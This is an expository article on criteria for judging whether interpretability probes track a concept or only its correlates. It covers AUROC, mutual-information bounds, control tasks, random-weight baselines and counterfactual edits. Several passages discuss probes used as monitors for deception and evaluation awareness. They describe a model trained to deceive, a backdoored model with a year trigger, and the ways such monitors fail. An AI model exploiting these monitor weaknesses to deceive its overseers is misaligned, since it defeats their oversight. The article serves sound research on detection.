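# Criteria for when an interpretability probe tracks a concept

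## What a probe is, and why accuracy does not show what it tracks

A probe is a small model that researchers train to read one property of an input from the internal state of a larger neural network. This property, called the target concept, may be grammatical (is this word a noun?), factual (is this sentence true?) or behavioural (is the network deceiving its user?). Probing is a method in interpretability, the branch of machine learning that studies what happens inside networks. It takes little compute, because the large network stays unchanged and the probe is often a single weighted sum. But a probe can be accurate without tracking the target concept, if it tracks something else that usually accompanied the concept in its training examples. Several criteria exist for distinguishing these cases, and they do not all measure the same thing.

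### From activations to a score

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. It passes these lists through a stack of layers, and each layer recomputes them using the surrounding text. An activation is the list that the model computes at one layer for one token or one input. It is a vector, usually with thousands of entries, and nobody chose what the entries should mean.

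A linear probe turns an activation h into a single number, the score:

s = w·h + b

Here w is a list of weights, one for each entry of h, w·h is the sum of the entries of h, each multiplied by its weight, and b is a constant. With h = (2, −1), w = (0.5, 1) and b = 0.3, the score is 1 − 1 + 0.3 = 0.3. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), a comparison of deception detectors, converts the score s to a probability with the logistic function 1/(1 + e^−s), which maps a score of 0 to 0.5 and a score of 2 to about 0.88.

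The weights come from labelled examples. Researchers collect inputs, mark each one +1 if the concept is present and −1 if it is absent, run the network on all of them and store the activations. An optimiser then adjusts w and b to make the average of log(1 + e^−ys) small, where y is the label. A positive example that scores 2 adds 0.13 to the total, while one that scores −2 adds 2.13, so the optimiser raises the scores of positive examples and lowers those of negative ones. *Telling FIBS* (2026) fits its linear sabotage detectors this way at six depths of a language model, which stays frozen. A cruder method uses no optimiser. It subtracts the mean activation of the negative examples from the mean of the positive ones and uses the difference as w.

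Researchers then test the probe on examples held out from training. Accuracy is the share of these that the probe classifies correctly at a chosen cut-off score. The other common measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), needs no cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example outscores a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. If two positives score 3 and 1 and two negatives score 2 and 0, three of the four possible pairs are in the right order, so AUROC is 0.75. A value of 1 means that every positive outscores every negative, 0.5 means chance-level ranking, and 0 means that every negative outscores every positive. Both accuracy and AUROC measure decodability, which is how well the probe predicts held-out labels of the concept.

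### Labels, and what travels with them

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that a probe needs a labelling function, a rule that assigns each input a value of the concept, so researchers can probe only for concepts they have defined precisely enough to build good data. A reference table is enough to label sentences about which country a city is in, but vaguer concepts need a judge. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), the labels come from another language model, so strictly speaking the probe learns to predict that model's verdicts. If the judge overreacted to alarming vocabulary, the probe could learn to do the same, and held-out accuracy would not reveal the problem because the same judge labels the held-out examples.

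Even correct labels can mislead when the concept is correlated with something else in the data. In *Decodability Is Not Validity*, Klein (2026) calls an attribute a nuisance if it is distinct from the target concept but may be correlated with it. One of Klein's data sets contains short biographies of surgeons and nurses, where 85% of the surgeons are men and 91% of the nurses are women. With equal numbers of each, a "surgeon probe" that read only gender would classify 88% of them correctly.

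That data set at least includes some female surgeons and male nurses, which a probe can learn from. In other data sets, the concept is completely tied to another feature. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, examined probes for whether a prompt comes from a test of the model or from an ordinary user. In the usual training data, every test prompt has the rigid layout of a benchmark, such as a question with four lettered options, and every ordinary prompt is casual chat. A probe trained on such data flagged 98.8% of the benchmark prompts as tests. But it also flagged 94.5% of ordinary users' requests after Devbunova had another model rewrite them in benchmark layout, and it flagged none of the test prompts written as conversation. Devbunova grants that those conversational prompts are only a stand-in for real informal tests, but the result on the rewritten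 requests is enough to show that this probe followed the layout.

### Two scores with the same AUROC

Klein gives a small example that shows why no amount of held-out testing on such data would have caught the problem. Let T be the target concept and N a nuisance, each either 0 or 1, so there are only four kinds of input. One score, s1 = T, measures only the concept, while the other, s2 = T + 0.5N, also includes some of the nuisance.

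| T | N | s1 = T | s2 = T + 0.5N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |

Under s1, every input with the concept scores 1 and every input without it scores 0, so AUROC is 1. Under s2, inputs with the concept score 1 or 1.5, and inputs without it score 0 or 0.5. Every input with the concept still scores higher than every input without it, so AUROC is again 1, and a cut-off at 0.75 gives both scores perfect accuracy. When N changes and T stays fixed, as between the first and second rows or the third and fourth, s1 does not change, but s2 moves by 0.5, half as far as it would if the concept itself had changed.

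A probe tracks a concept when its score changes as the concept changes and stays the same when only the concept's correlates change. By this standard, s1 tracks T and s2 tracks it only partly. AUROC doesn't distinguish them because it depends only on the order of the scores. A larger test set would only give a more precise estimate of the AUROC they share.

If anything, the example understates how much dependence on the nuisance a high AUROC can hide. With a weight of 1.5 on N, the score depends more on the nuisance than on the concept. An input with N but not T scores 1.5 and outranks an input with T but not N, which scores 1. If T and N are independent and each is present half the time, this mistake affects a quarter of all pairs and AUROC drops to 0.75, which anybody would notice. But if T and N agree in 90% of the examples of each class, each of these two kinds of input makes up only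 a tenth of its class. The mistake then affects one pair in a hundred, and AUROC is 0.99. A score that equalled N and ignored T would still reach 0.90.

Real probes behave the same way. Klein found that when training data was correlated to that degree, probes with statistically equivalent AUROC differed up to several-fold in their response to the nuisance in three of the four settings tried.

In a game from *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026), a language model receives a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should report it truthfully to an ally but report the opposite to a rival. Suppose somebody trains a "truth probe" on the ally conversations only. In all of them, the true bit is the same as the answer the game prescribes, so training on either label produces the same probe. The data therefore don't determine whether it should be called a truth probe or a prescribed-answer probe. The distinction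 matters on rival conversations, where the two labels are opposites. Jayabahu compared a probe trained under one wording of the instructions with another carried over from a different wording. Both classified held-out ally conversations with an accuracy of 1.000, but on the same set of rival conversations, their AUROCs for the true bit were 0.080 and 0.986, respectively.

Sharkey and colleagues allow that a probe that picks up a merely correlated signal can be acceptable, provided the correlation also holds where the probe will run. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, defend one detector on similar grounds. Its target was a model with a planted trigger, which behaved normally until the prompt indicated a certain year. The detector's direction came from contrasting "yes" with "no" as answers to questions such as whether the model was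 doing something dangerous, and it picked out the triggered inputs with an AUROC above 0.99. The researchers who built it suspected that triggered and untriggered activations lay so far apart that many directions would have separated them. Such a detector may be good enough as a filter, but its accuracy is a weak reason to call the direction a danger detector. The success also did not carry over to falsehoods that a model produced while playing a character. When von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tried a probe built the same way on these, its AUROC was 0.549, barely above chance.

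### What "the probe found the concept" can mean

Researchers who say that a probe has found a concept may be making any of three claims. In the case of the biographies, the weakest is that the activations contain enough information to tell surgeons from nurses. The second is that the probe's score tracks occupation, meaning that it changes with occupation and does not change with gender. The third is that the network uses the information the probe reads, so that its output, such as a sentence about the person's working day, causally depends on that information.

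None of these guarantees the next. Activations may carry full information about occupation while a badly trained probe reads mostly gender from them. A probe may track occupation perfectly by reading leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses, a possibility that Barez and colleagues stress. A probe labeled "occupation" may also read gender, which the network does use to choose pronouns. Changing the activation along the probe's direction would then alter the output even though the label is wrong.

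Much of this confusion comes from the word "represents", which different fields use differently. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, a joint paper by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, sort the usages into three levels. At Level 1, representation as information, a state represents whatever it statistically depends on, so long as the dependence is not spurious. A person's heart rate represents their excitement in this sense. At Level 2, representation as usable, the information must also bear on the system's goals or come in a format that later processing could exploit. The retina's signals, for example, contain the identity of the object in view, but in a format so tangled that the brain needs several further stages to extract it. At Level 3, representation as used, the state must affect what happens downstream.

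Baker and colleagues place linear decoding at Level 2, because choosing a linear probe assumes something about which formats are usable. A successful linear probe therefore shows slightly more than that the information is present, but much less than that the system uses it. They also insist that the levels are not a ranking and suit different research projects. That seems right, but it does not justify using evidence from one level to support a claim at another. In an informal poll they held at a neuroscience conference in 2024, some researchers said they thought about representation at a higher level than the one at which they published, and none reported the reverse.

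The claim about use corresponds to Level 3 and the claim about information to Level 1. Tracking has no level, because the levels classify states of the network, whereas tracking is a property of the probe's score. Under Level 1, a state represents everything it reliably correlates with, so an activation that correlates with both occupation and gender represents both, and there is no need to choose between them. The need to choose arises because the researcher has labeled the data with only one concept.

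Level 1 does not allow for error either. Baker and colleagues imagine a person in prism glasses that flip the visual image, who reaches left for an object on the right. The person's visual system carries as much information about the object as anyone else's, so a purely informational account gives no basis for saying that it has the location wrong. Error raises a separate ambiguity for probes, which could track either a property of the world or the network's view of it. Suppose a network has learned a false belief about the capital of some country. A probe that scores the false sentence as true matches the network's belief, even though it is wrong about the capital.

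A probe might also track the model's default belief, which can differ from what the model says in role-play. A model told to play a flat-earther will deny that the Earth is a globe, although the same model says it is one in its default role of assistant. Von Klinski and colleagues want their probe to follow the default belief, which they define as the stance the assistant consistently takes when it has no incentive to lie. They sampled five answers to each question to establish that belief, and discarded the questions on which the assistant disagreed with the facts. This suited their purpose of recovering knowledge that the model demonstrably has. But it also gave default belief and truth identical labels throughout their data, as happened with truth and the prescribed answer among Jayabahu's allies, so even a perfect score on that data could not show which of the two a probe follows.

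### Why the distinction has become pressing

For most of their history, probes were used mainly in research, where a mislabelled one led to little worse than a mistaken paper. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how researchers have since turned them into safety monitors, including monitors for deceptive intent. Others use probes to find out whether a model can tell that it is being tested, which bears on whether anyone should trust the test. In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues showed that linear probes separate test prompts from real ones in Llama-3.3-70B, and took this to suggest that the model represents the distinction. In 2026 Anthropic said that the internal representations of its model Sonnet 5 appear largely able to distinguish evaluations from real usage. After Devbunova's work, anyone who makes such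 a claim has to rule out that the probe is responding to the layout of the prompts, though that work used a smaller model and different prompts and does not refute either statement.

A lie detector that tracks obedience to instructions will miss a lie the model was told to tell. The opposite mistake is to conclude that a deceptive model has learned to hide the truth because a truth probe scores far below chance on it. Jayabahu used reward to train a model to deceive rivals, and probes fitted on conversations with allies scored an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals. Probes fitted on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the information was still present. These probes had more examples to learn from, however, and they may have read only a stored copy of the bit, which the prompt states outright.

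The first proposed criteria concern information. Researchers compare a probe's accuracy on the real labels with its accuracy on arbitrary ones, to check that the answer comes from the activations and not from the probe's capacity to memorise. They can then vary the correlates while keeping the concept the same, as the table did on paper, but they must first list the possible correlates. A logical criterion may help with correlates missing from the list. A concept such as truth satisfies relations that one can write down (a sentence is true exactly when its negation is false), and a probe's scores should satisfy them too, though other concepts may satisfy the same relations. The next criteria are causal. Researchers alter the activation and observe the output, with further checks for interventions that work for the wrong reason. They can then ask whether a wrong reading is the probe's error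 or the network's, and what could replace the logical test for concepts whose defining relations nobody can state.

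## Whether the activations carry information about the concept at all

The weakest claim is that the activations contain information about the concept. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) holds that this is true if and only if someone can find a probe for the concept whose average loss on held-out examples falls below a chosen threshold. Harding combines this criterion with two others, on whether the network uses the information and whether it can misrepresent the concept.

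The loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the probe gave to the correct label. For a two-way label, this is the same log(1 + e^−ys) that the optimiser minimises when fitting a linear probe. Harding sets the threshold on the loss rather than on accuracy because the loss is directly linked to information theory.

### What a low loss guarantees

The entropy H(Z) measures how uncertain the label Z is before anyone looks at the activations. It is 1 bit for a two-way label whose values are equally common. The conditional entropy H(Z|h) is the uncertainty that remains for somebody who knows the activation h. The difference between them is the mutual information:

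I(Z;h) = H(Z) − H(Z|h)

Nobody can compute H(Z|h) directly. It depends on the true probability p of each label given each activation, and in a space with thousands of dimensions the same activation hardly ever turns up twice. But a probe supplies its own estimate q of those probabilities, and its expected cross-entropy splits into two parts:

cross-entropy = H(Z|h) + average KL(p‖q)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, so the cross-entropy is at least H(Z|h), and therefore

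I(Z;h) ≥ H(Z) − cross-entropy.

Harding takes this bound from Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*.

Suppose again that a target concept T and a nuisance N are each present in half the examples and agree in 90% of them, and that the activations contain N but no other information about T. H(T) is 1 bit, and knowing N leaves −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.47 bits of uncertainty about T, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits. Now compare three probes that predict T from N with 90% accuracy but differ in the probability they give to the value matching N. A probe that always gives it 0.9 has a loss of 0.47 bits, so the lower bound on the mutual information, H(T) minus the loss, equals the true 0.53 bits. With 0.8, the loss is 0.52 bits and the lower bound falls to 0.48 bits. With 0.9999, the loss is 1.33 bits and the lower bound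 is −0.33 bits, which is uninformative because mutual information cannot be negative.

A high loss is therefore not evidence that the information is missing. Pimentel and colleagues probed BERT, a language model from 2018, for parts of speech in eleven languages. In English, their probe left 0.23 of the original 3.61 bits of uncertainty, compared with 0.39 bits for a probe that saw only a standard vector for each word, regardless of context. In Turkish, the BERT probe left 0.36 bits and the word-vector probe left 0.23. BERT's activation for a word in context determines which word it is, so it must contain at least as much information about the part of speech as the word alone. The Turkish BERT probe must have failed to extract some of that information. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) probes five variants of a model that handles images and text. For three of them, the lower bound on the information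 is zero because the probes had a higher loss than guessing from the label frequencies.

The example also shows how easy Harding's criterion is to satisfy. The activations contain nothing about T except what can be inferred from N, yet a probe correctly shows that they share half a bit of mutual information with T.

### A strong enough probe can do the work itself

A deeper problem would remain even if the data had no nuisances. A network computes its activations from its input, and by the data-processing inequality no computation can add information about a property of that input. A layer therefore contains at most as much information about the property as the original text. Pimentel and colleagues show that it contains exactly as much if different sentences always produce different activations, which is a mild assumption for vectors of real numbers if one ignores rounding. One could then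 in principle reconstruct the sentence from the activations, so they contain all the information about its grammar that the sentence does.

This argument does not depend on what the network has learned. Suppose we attached a second large language model to the first layer of a network and trained the second model to classify sentences as true or false. It might do very well, and the first layer would then bear information about truth by Harding's criterion, even though the second model did all the processing needed to interpret the sentences.

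Pimentel and colleagues argue that if the aim is to estimate mutual information, there is no difference between a probe that has learned the task and activations that encode the answer. They say researchers should therefore always choose the most accurate probe, however complex, because it gives the tightest bound. They concede that perfect probes would teach us about language but nothing about the network. Mutual information, I(Z;h), is thus a poor measure of what most researchers hope to learn from a probe, and Pimentel and colleagues suggest studying how easy the information is to extract.

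### Arbitrary labels and smaller probes

The classic remedies date from 2019 and 2020. Barez and colleagues recount that several years of probing had by then found many kinds of information in activations. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) wanted to know how much of a probe's accuracy came from its own capacity to learn. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for 45 part-of-speech tags. Then they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same in every sentence. The activations cannot encode this arbitrary assignment, so a probe can only succeed by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Memorising also improves accuracy on the held-out sentences, because they mostly reuse the same words.

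Control-task selectivity is the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on the arbitrary ones.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags (%) | Arbitrary tags (%) | Control-task selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large probe is a tenth of a point more accurate than the linear one on the real tags, and it learns the arbitrary tags almost as well as the real ones. Shrinking its hidden layer a hundredfold barely reduces accuracy. Dropout, then the most popular way to constrain such probes, did not help, as control-task selectivity fell from 4.5 to 4.1.

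Pimentel and colleagues objected that memorising words is part of knowing a language, so it is odd to prefer probes that are bad at it. Accuracy on the arbitrary labels also depends on the activations as well as the probe. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), it dropped substantially when the activations came from a random model, although the labels were just as arbitrary. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) reports negative control-task selectivity throughout training for the length and depth of grammatical links between words. These properties depend on context, whereas the arbitrary labels depend only on which word it is, which a linear probe can read easily. Selectivity still rose steadily during training, so a negative value hardly shows that the model learned nothing about grammar.

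One can also limit the probe itself, usually by making it linear. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes an alternative that doesn't require tuning the probe's size. The method measures how many bits it takes to transmit the labels using the probe, and the probe's complexity adds to the total.

Control labels are still in regular use, but many current papers use a weaker version that shuffles the labels example by example. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), probes with three possible labels reached accuracies between 0.69 and 0.91 across thirteen models, and 0.332 on average after shuffling. Any probe would fall to chance on this test, however powerful, because memorising randomly labelled training examples doesn't help it predict the random labels of new ones. Hewitt and Liang's version could expose an overly powerful probe because the held-out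 data repeated the same words with the same arbitrary tags, so a probe could score well by memorising them. Shuffling can catch mistakes such as scoring a probe on its own training examples, but it is a poor test of the probe's capacity.

A good control keeps some structure that the probe might exploit. For example, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether transplanting an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. Activations from earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control shuffles the labels only among activations at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate. All 50 of the main probes still beat it, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for the other. But this control accounts for position only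 because someone thought of it. The probe that recognised benchmark layout would easily pass an ordinary shuffled-label control, because layout does not predict shuffled labels.

### Information relative to a decoder

Limiting the probe seems arbitrary as long as the goal is mutual information. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, changed the goal. They start from an encrypted message, which has high mutual information with the sender's plans, because somebody with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. For everyone else it is useless. So they define information relative to a family V of permitted decoders:

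I_V(h→Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z|h)

H_V(Z) is the lowest expected cross-entropy that any decoder in V can achieve without the activation, and H_V(Z|h) is the lowest that any can achieve with it. The difference, H_V(Z) − H_V(Z|h), is ordinary mutual information if V contains every possible function, and the information a linear probe can use if V contains only linear probes.

Unlike mutual information, usable information can grow through computation. Decrypting a message doesn't increase its mutual information with the plans it describes, but it greatly increases the information a human reader can use. Similarly, a network's later layers can make a property easier to read than it was in the input. Usable information therefore gives a precise meaning to the idea of information being in a usable format. For suitably limited families of predictors, Xu and colleagues also prove that the error in estimating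 usable information from a finite sample shrinks as the sample grows.

*Reasoning Theater* (2026) shows how much the choice of probe family matters. It trains probes to predict the final answers of the model DeepSeek-R1 to multiple-choice questions. The best linear probe was right 31.85% of the time, slightly better than chance. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, reached 87.98%. Whether the activations carry the answer in usable form therefore depends on the decoder. The paper also trains the attention probe on random labels, gets 28.24%, and concludes that the successful probe reads out information and does no extra computation. That doesn't follow, because a probe that did a lot of computation would also have failed to learn the answers from random labels.

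Usable information also has practical limits. *Data Checklist* (2024) notes that when the decoders are neural networks, training may not find the best one in the family, so the measured value again depends on how well training went. According to *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026), estimates also assume that the training and held-out data come from the same distribution, which is often untrue for a safety monitor in use. Researchers must also choose the family of decoders. To learn what information the rest of the network could use, they should choose decoders that resemble its later layers, but Harding considers it an open question which probes do.

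By convention, researchers now mostly use a linear probe and a few baselines. One useful baseline leaves out the network. For example, *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) includes a classifier given only short strings of characters from the text, to measure how well surface wording alone predicts the labels. For monitors, where detection matters more than explanation, a stronger probe can be better. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* compares linear probes with more complex probes and with language models used as classifiers.

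### Networks with random weights

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The researchers had deliberately not corrected for testing a very large number of regions, some of which will match by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gathers similar results for neural networks. Maps of the input features that influence a network's output can still look plausible after its weights are randomised. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many rarely active features, find apparently meaningful features in random networks, as *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) also reports. Even some causal methods produce explanations of random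 networks. A simple probe on a BERT with entirely random weights also predicted, with better than chance accuracy, whether film reviews were positive.

For probes, this is roughly what we would expect from the data-processing inequality. Random layers scramble the input without erasing it, so reviews that contain "wonderful" still produce different activations from reviews that contain "awful", and a probe trained on labelled examples can learn to tell them apart.

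The proposed remedy is to change what counts as chance. Researchers run the whole analysis on the trained network and again on B copies with random weights, training a new probe each time. If k of the copies score at least as high as the trained network, the p-value is

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

If B = 100 and no random copy does as well, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. If seven do as well, p is 8/101, or about 0.08, which is above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

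*Dead Salmons* applies this test to three probing tasks. On film reviews, every layer of the trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random copies, though the gap grew in the later layers. On parts of speech, only the middle layers passed the test. The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160m's activations on their names. For this task, the copies kept the trained word embeddings and randomised only the layers above them. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the final layer, while trained layers increased it slightly, and the final trained layers clearly beat the random copies.

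More broadly, *Dead Salmons* proposes treating every interpretability finding as a statistical estimate. Researchers would report its uncertainty, compare it with stated alternatives and say whether other explanations fit equally well. Random weights are one such alternative. The paper also lists random rotations of the activations, but a linear probe trained on rotated activations can learn weights rotated to match and get exactly the same scores, so no linear probe could beat that baseline.

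Probing a random network can reveal a problem that shuffled labels would miss. In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2025) probed a network that builds molecules step by step and had been trained with drug-likeness as its reward. Linear probes read drug-likeness and other chemical properties from an untrained network of the same design essentially as well as from the trained one, to within 0.005 for drug-likeness. The information came from the description of atoms and bonds that both networks receive. Training made more difference in *The Signs Were Always There* (2026), where a search for readable features scored 0.76 to 0.84 on three trained models and 0.60 to 0.68 on random versions of them. Even so, a good part of the trained models' margin over 0.5 did not come from training.

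Some papers randomise the probe instead of the network. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trains directions to distinguish tests from real use. When it replaces them with random directions, AUROC falls to about 0.5 in all six models. So not just any direction separates the two sets of prompts. But a probe trained on a random network might also separate them, particularly if the two sets differ in layout.

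A trained network's activations can carry information about a concept even when a probe does no better on them than on a random network's. BERT's lower layers carry part-of-speech information, much of it inherited from the word embeddings, and the network may well use it. Probes can also reach similar accuracy in different ways. In part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang's larger probe reached 97.0% on ELMo's second layer and 97.1% on an untrained network that kept ELMo's word embeddings. On the arbitrary tags, however, it reached about 88% on ELMo's second layer and about 95% on the untrained network, which suggests that it relied less on word identity in the trained model.

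If a probe beats the baseline, training has made the labels easier for that kind of probe to predict than random processing of the same input would. Unlike high accuracy alone, this is evidence about the network. It is not evidence that the network uses what the probe reads, and it does not establish which property the probe reads. A language model learns a great deal about gender from ordinary text, so a "surgeon probe" that read only gender could beat a hundred random networks.

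## Changing the correlates while the concept stays the same

A "surgeon probe" that reads only gender can beat every informational baseline, but a small edit to the input exposes it. Changing "he" to "she" and "Robert" to "Anna" in a male surgeon's biography, while keeping the mention of the operating theatre, leaves the occupation the same. A probe that tracks occupation should therefore return the same score, while one that reads gender will shift towards "nurse".

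A probe tracks a concept if its score would change when the concept changed, but not when only a correlate changed.

### Knowledge and mental tests

The word "tracking" comes from the theory of knowledge. Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, an extract from his 1981 book *Philosophical Explanations*, proposes that a true belief counts as knowledge if it meets two conditions: the person would not believe the claim if it were false, and would believe it if it were true. A belief that meets both "tracks the truth". Fred Dretske and Alvin Goldman had already put forward versions of the first condition in the 1970s, as Becker and Black point out in *The resilience of sensitivity*.

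Nozick discusses a driver called Henry, who sees a barn from the road and believes it is a barn. If the region is full of papier-mâché copies, Henry doesn't know that it is a barn, because he would have believed the same of a copy. He may well know it from the same glance if the only copies are in another country.

Nozick's conditions concern only situations close to the actual one. A belief that something is a barn can therefore rest on a correlate, such as how it looks from the road, and still track the truth wherever that correlate is reliable. The standard for probes is stricter because it requires the score to stay the same when only the correlate changes, however rarely that happens where the probe is used. Nozick's conditions may be enough for a working monitor, but a researcher who claims that a direction in the activations is the occupation direction needs the stricter standard.

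The strict standard has a precedent in psychological testing. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, argued that a new test should agree with independent ways of measuring the same trait (convergent validation) and should not agree too closely with tests of other traits (discriminant validation). A classic failure they discuss is a 1930s test of social intelligence. Three of its parts, on memory for faces, sense of humour and recognising mental states, correlated at 0.23 to 0.31 with one another and at 0.29 to 0.48 with parts of a test of general mental alertness. The scores therefore gave no reason to think that social intelligence was a separate trait.

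Campbell and Fiske also distinguished validity from reliability, which is agreement between two nearly identical methods. Getting the same direction after retraining a probe on a fresh sample of the same data is evidence only of reliability, because both samples contain the same correlations.

Klein applies discriminant validation to probes with one qualification. Because surgeons are mostly men, a good occupation score will correlate with gender across a set of biographies, but it must not depend on gender among surgeons or among nurses.

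### How Klein measured it

Klein used two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and four pairs of target and nuisance. In restaurant reviews, the target was the opinion of the service and the nuisance was the opinion of the food. In biographies, the target was occupation and the nuisance was gender. In product reviews, the target was a negative opinion, and Klein tested two nuisances separately, negation words such as "not" and the writers' references to themselves.

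Each pair came with edits meant to flip only the nuisance. Crowd workers had written the restaurant edits for an existing data set. A language model wrote the others, for example changing "doesn't work" to "fails" to remove a negation, or "Would recommend" to "I would recommend" to add a first person. Klein then had two language models compare each text with its edited version, without labeling the original or stating the intended change. Klein kept an edit only if both models rated the target as unchanged and the text as still fluent, with no other major change of meaning. For the product reviews, Klein also used a word list to check that the nuisance had flipped, and kept an edit only if both models rated the opinion as equally strong.

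The main measure is a normalised shift:

CF_N = (average change in score when the nuisance flips) / (average gap in score between the two target classes)

The change is positive if its direction matches the training correlation, such as towards "surgeon" when the edit changes a woman to a man. The gap is measured on texts in which target and nuisance are uncorrelated. A CF_N of 0 means no net shift, and 1 means the nuisance edit moves the score as far as a change of class would. The score T + 0.5N from the earlier table has a CF_N of 0.5.

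Any edit moves an activation a little, so Klein also made placebo edits that replaced neutral words with synonyms. These moved the scores by a median of only 0.01 to 0.06 of the gap.

For each setting and model, Klein fitted 70 ordinary linear probes, using several fitting methods at seven depths. The table gives results for training data in which target and nuisance agreed in 90% of examples. It includes only probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best probe's, within a margin of 0.01.

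| Target / nuisance | Best AUROC (Qwen) | CF_N, Qwen | CF_N, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service / food | 0.966 | 0.54 to 0.83 | 0.25 to 0.63 |
| Surgeon or nurse / gender | 0.998 | 0.09 to 0.42 | 0.11 to 0.33 |
| Negative opinion / first person | 0.993 | 0.11 to 0.22 | 0.06 to 0.25 |
| Negative opinion / negation | 0.992 | 0.03 to 0.12 | 0.02 to 0.11 |

For the worst of these restaurant probes, editing the reviewer's opinion of the food moved the "service" score 83% of the way to the other class. AUROC is not even a rough guide to this problem, since its rank correlation with CF_N across the more accurate probes ranged from −0.61 in one setting to +0.38 in another.

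Klein also had edits that reversed the opinion of the service and left the opinion of the food unchanged. Every near-best restaurant probe responded to these about as it should, by 0.84 to 1.19 of the gap, but their responses to food edits ranged from −0.10 to 0.89. All of these probes would have passed the natural first check, which is whether the score follows the concept.

### Horse probes that have never seen a horse

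A cruder vision experiment supports the same point. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained linear probes for 148 kinds of object on activations of ResNet50, an image classifier. For each object, they then trained a second probe using the first probe's false positives as its positive examples. The second "horse" probe was therefore trained without any pictures of horses. On average, the second probes still classified 74% of test pictures correctly, compared with 81% for the first.

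The two probes for an object also pointed in similar directions, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.62 (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones). Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues take this as a sign that ordinary probes rely heavily on spurious features. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the second probe's positive examples were ones the ordinary probe had scored highly, which made some resemblance inevitable. A cow mistaken for a horse may well also share real features with horses.

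Their other test is closer to Klein's. When they pasted the objects onto random backgrounds, the accuracy of the ordinary probes fell from 0.829 to 0.551, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Part of that drop may have occurred because the network itself handles such collages badly. But probes they had trained to respond to the object's own region of the picture fell only from 0.633 to 0.590. These probes were therefore more accurate than the ordinary ones on the collages, despite being much less accurate on the original pictures.

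### Where the dependence comes from

A correlation in a probe's training data can be enough to make the probe depend on a nuisance, even one that does not normally accompany the concept. In Klein's product reviews, negation words occur in 64% of negative reviews and 30% of positive ones, while first-person references are about equally common in both. When Klein built training sets with the same 90% agreement for each, the median CF_N of the more accurate probes was 0.12 to 0.17 for first person and only 0.05 to 0.06 for negation.

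Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, found the same effect while auditing a skin-cancer classifier. The classifier's training pictures never showed a microscope lens. They probed it on sets of pictures in which the correlation between the lens and melanoma ranged from 0.30 to 0.94. The probe's score for the lens rose with the correlation, to up to 12% of the total across all the concepts they tested. An auditor who relied on this score would have attributed to the classifier a shortcut that it could not have learned.

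In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences and varied the correlation between concepts such as positive sentiment and scientific subject matter. Their probes held steady up to a correlation of 0.5 and then degraded. Klein's intermediate training sets, with 70% agreement, have a correlation of 0.4. Near-best probes trained on them had a CF_N of at most 0.14 in the biographies and product reviews, which is consistent with that threshold. But in the restaurant reviews CF_N reached 0.54 for Qwen, so a correlation below 0.5 is not always safe.

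Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe can learn to use a correlate even when the concept's own features are enough for perfect accuracy. Their proof concerns max-margin probes, which put the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Logistic probes approach the same solution if they train for long enough on perfectly separable data without a penalty on large weights.

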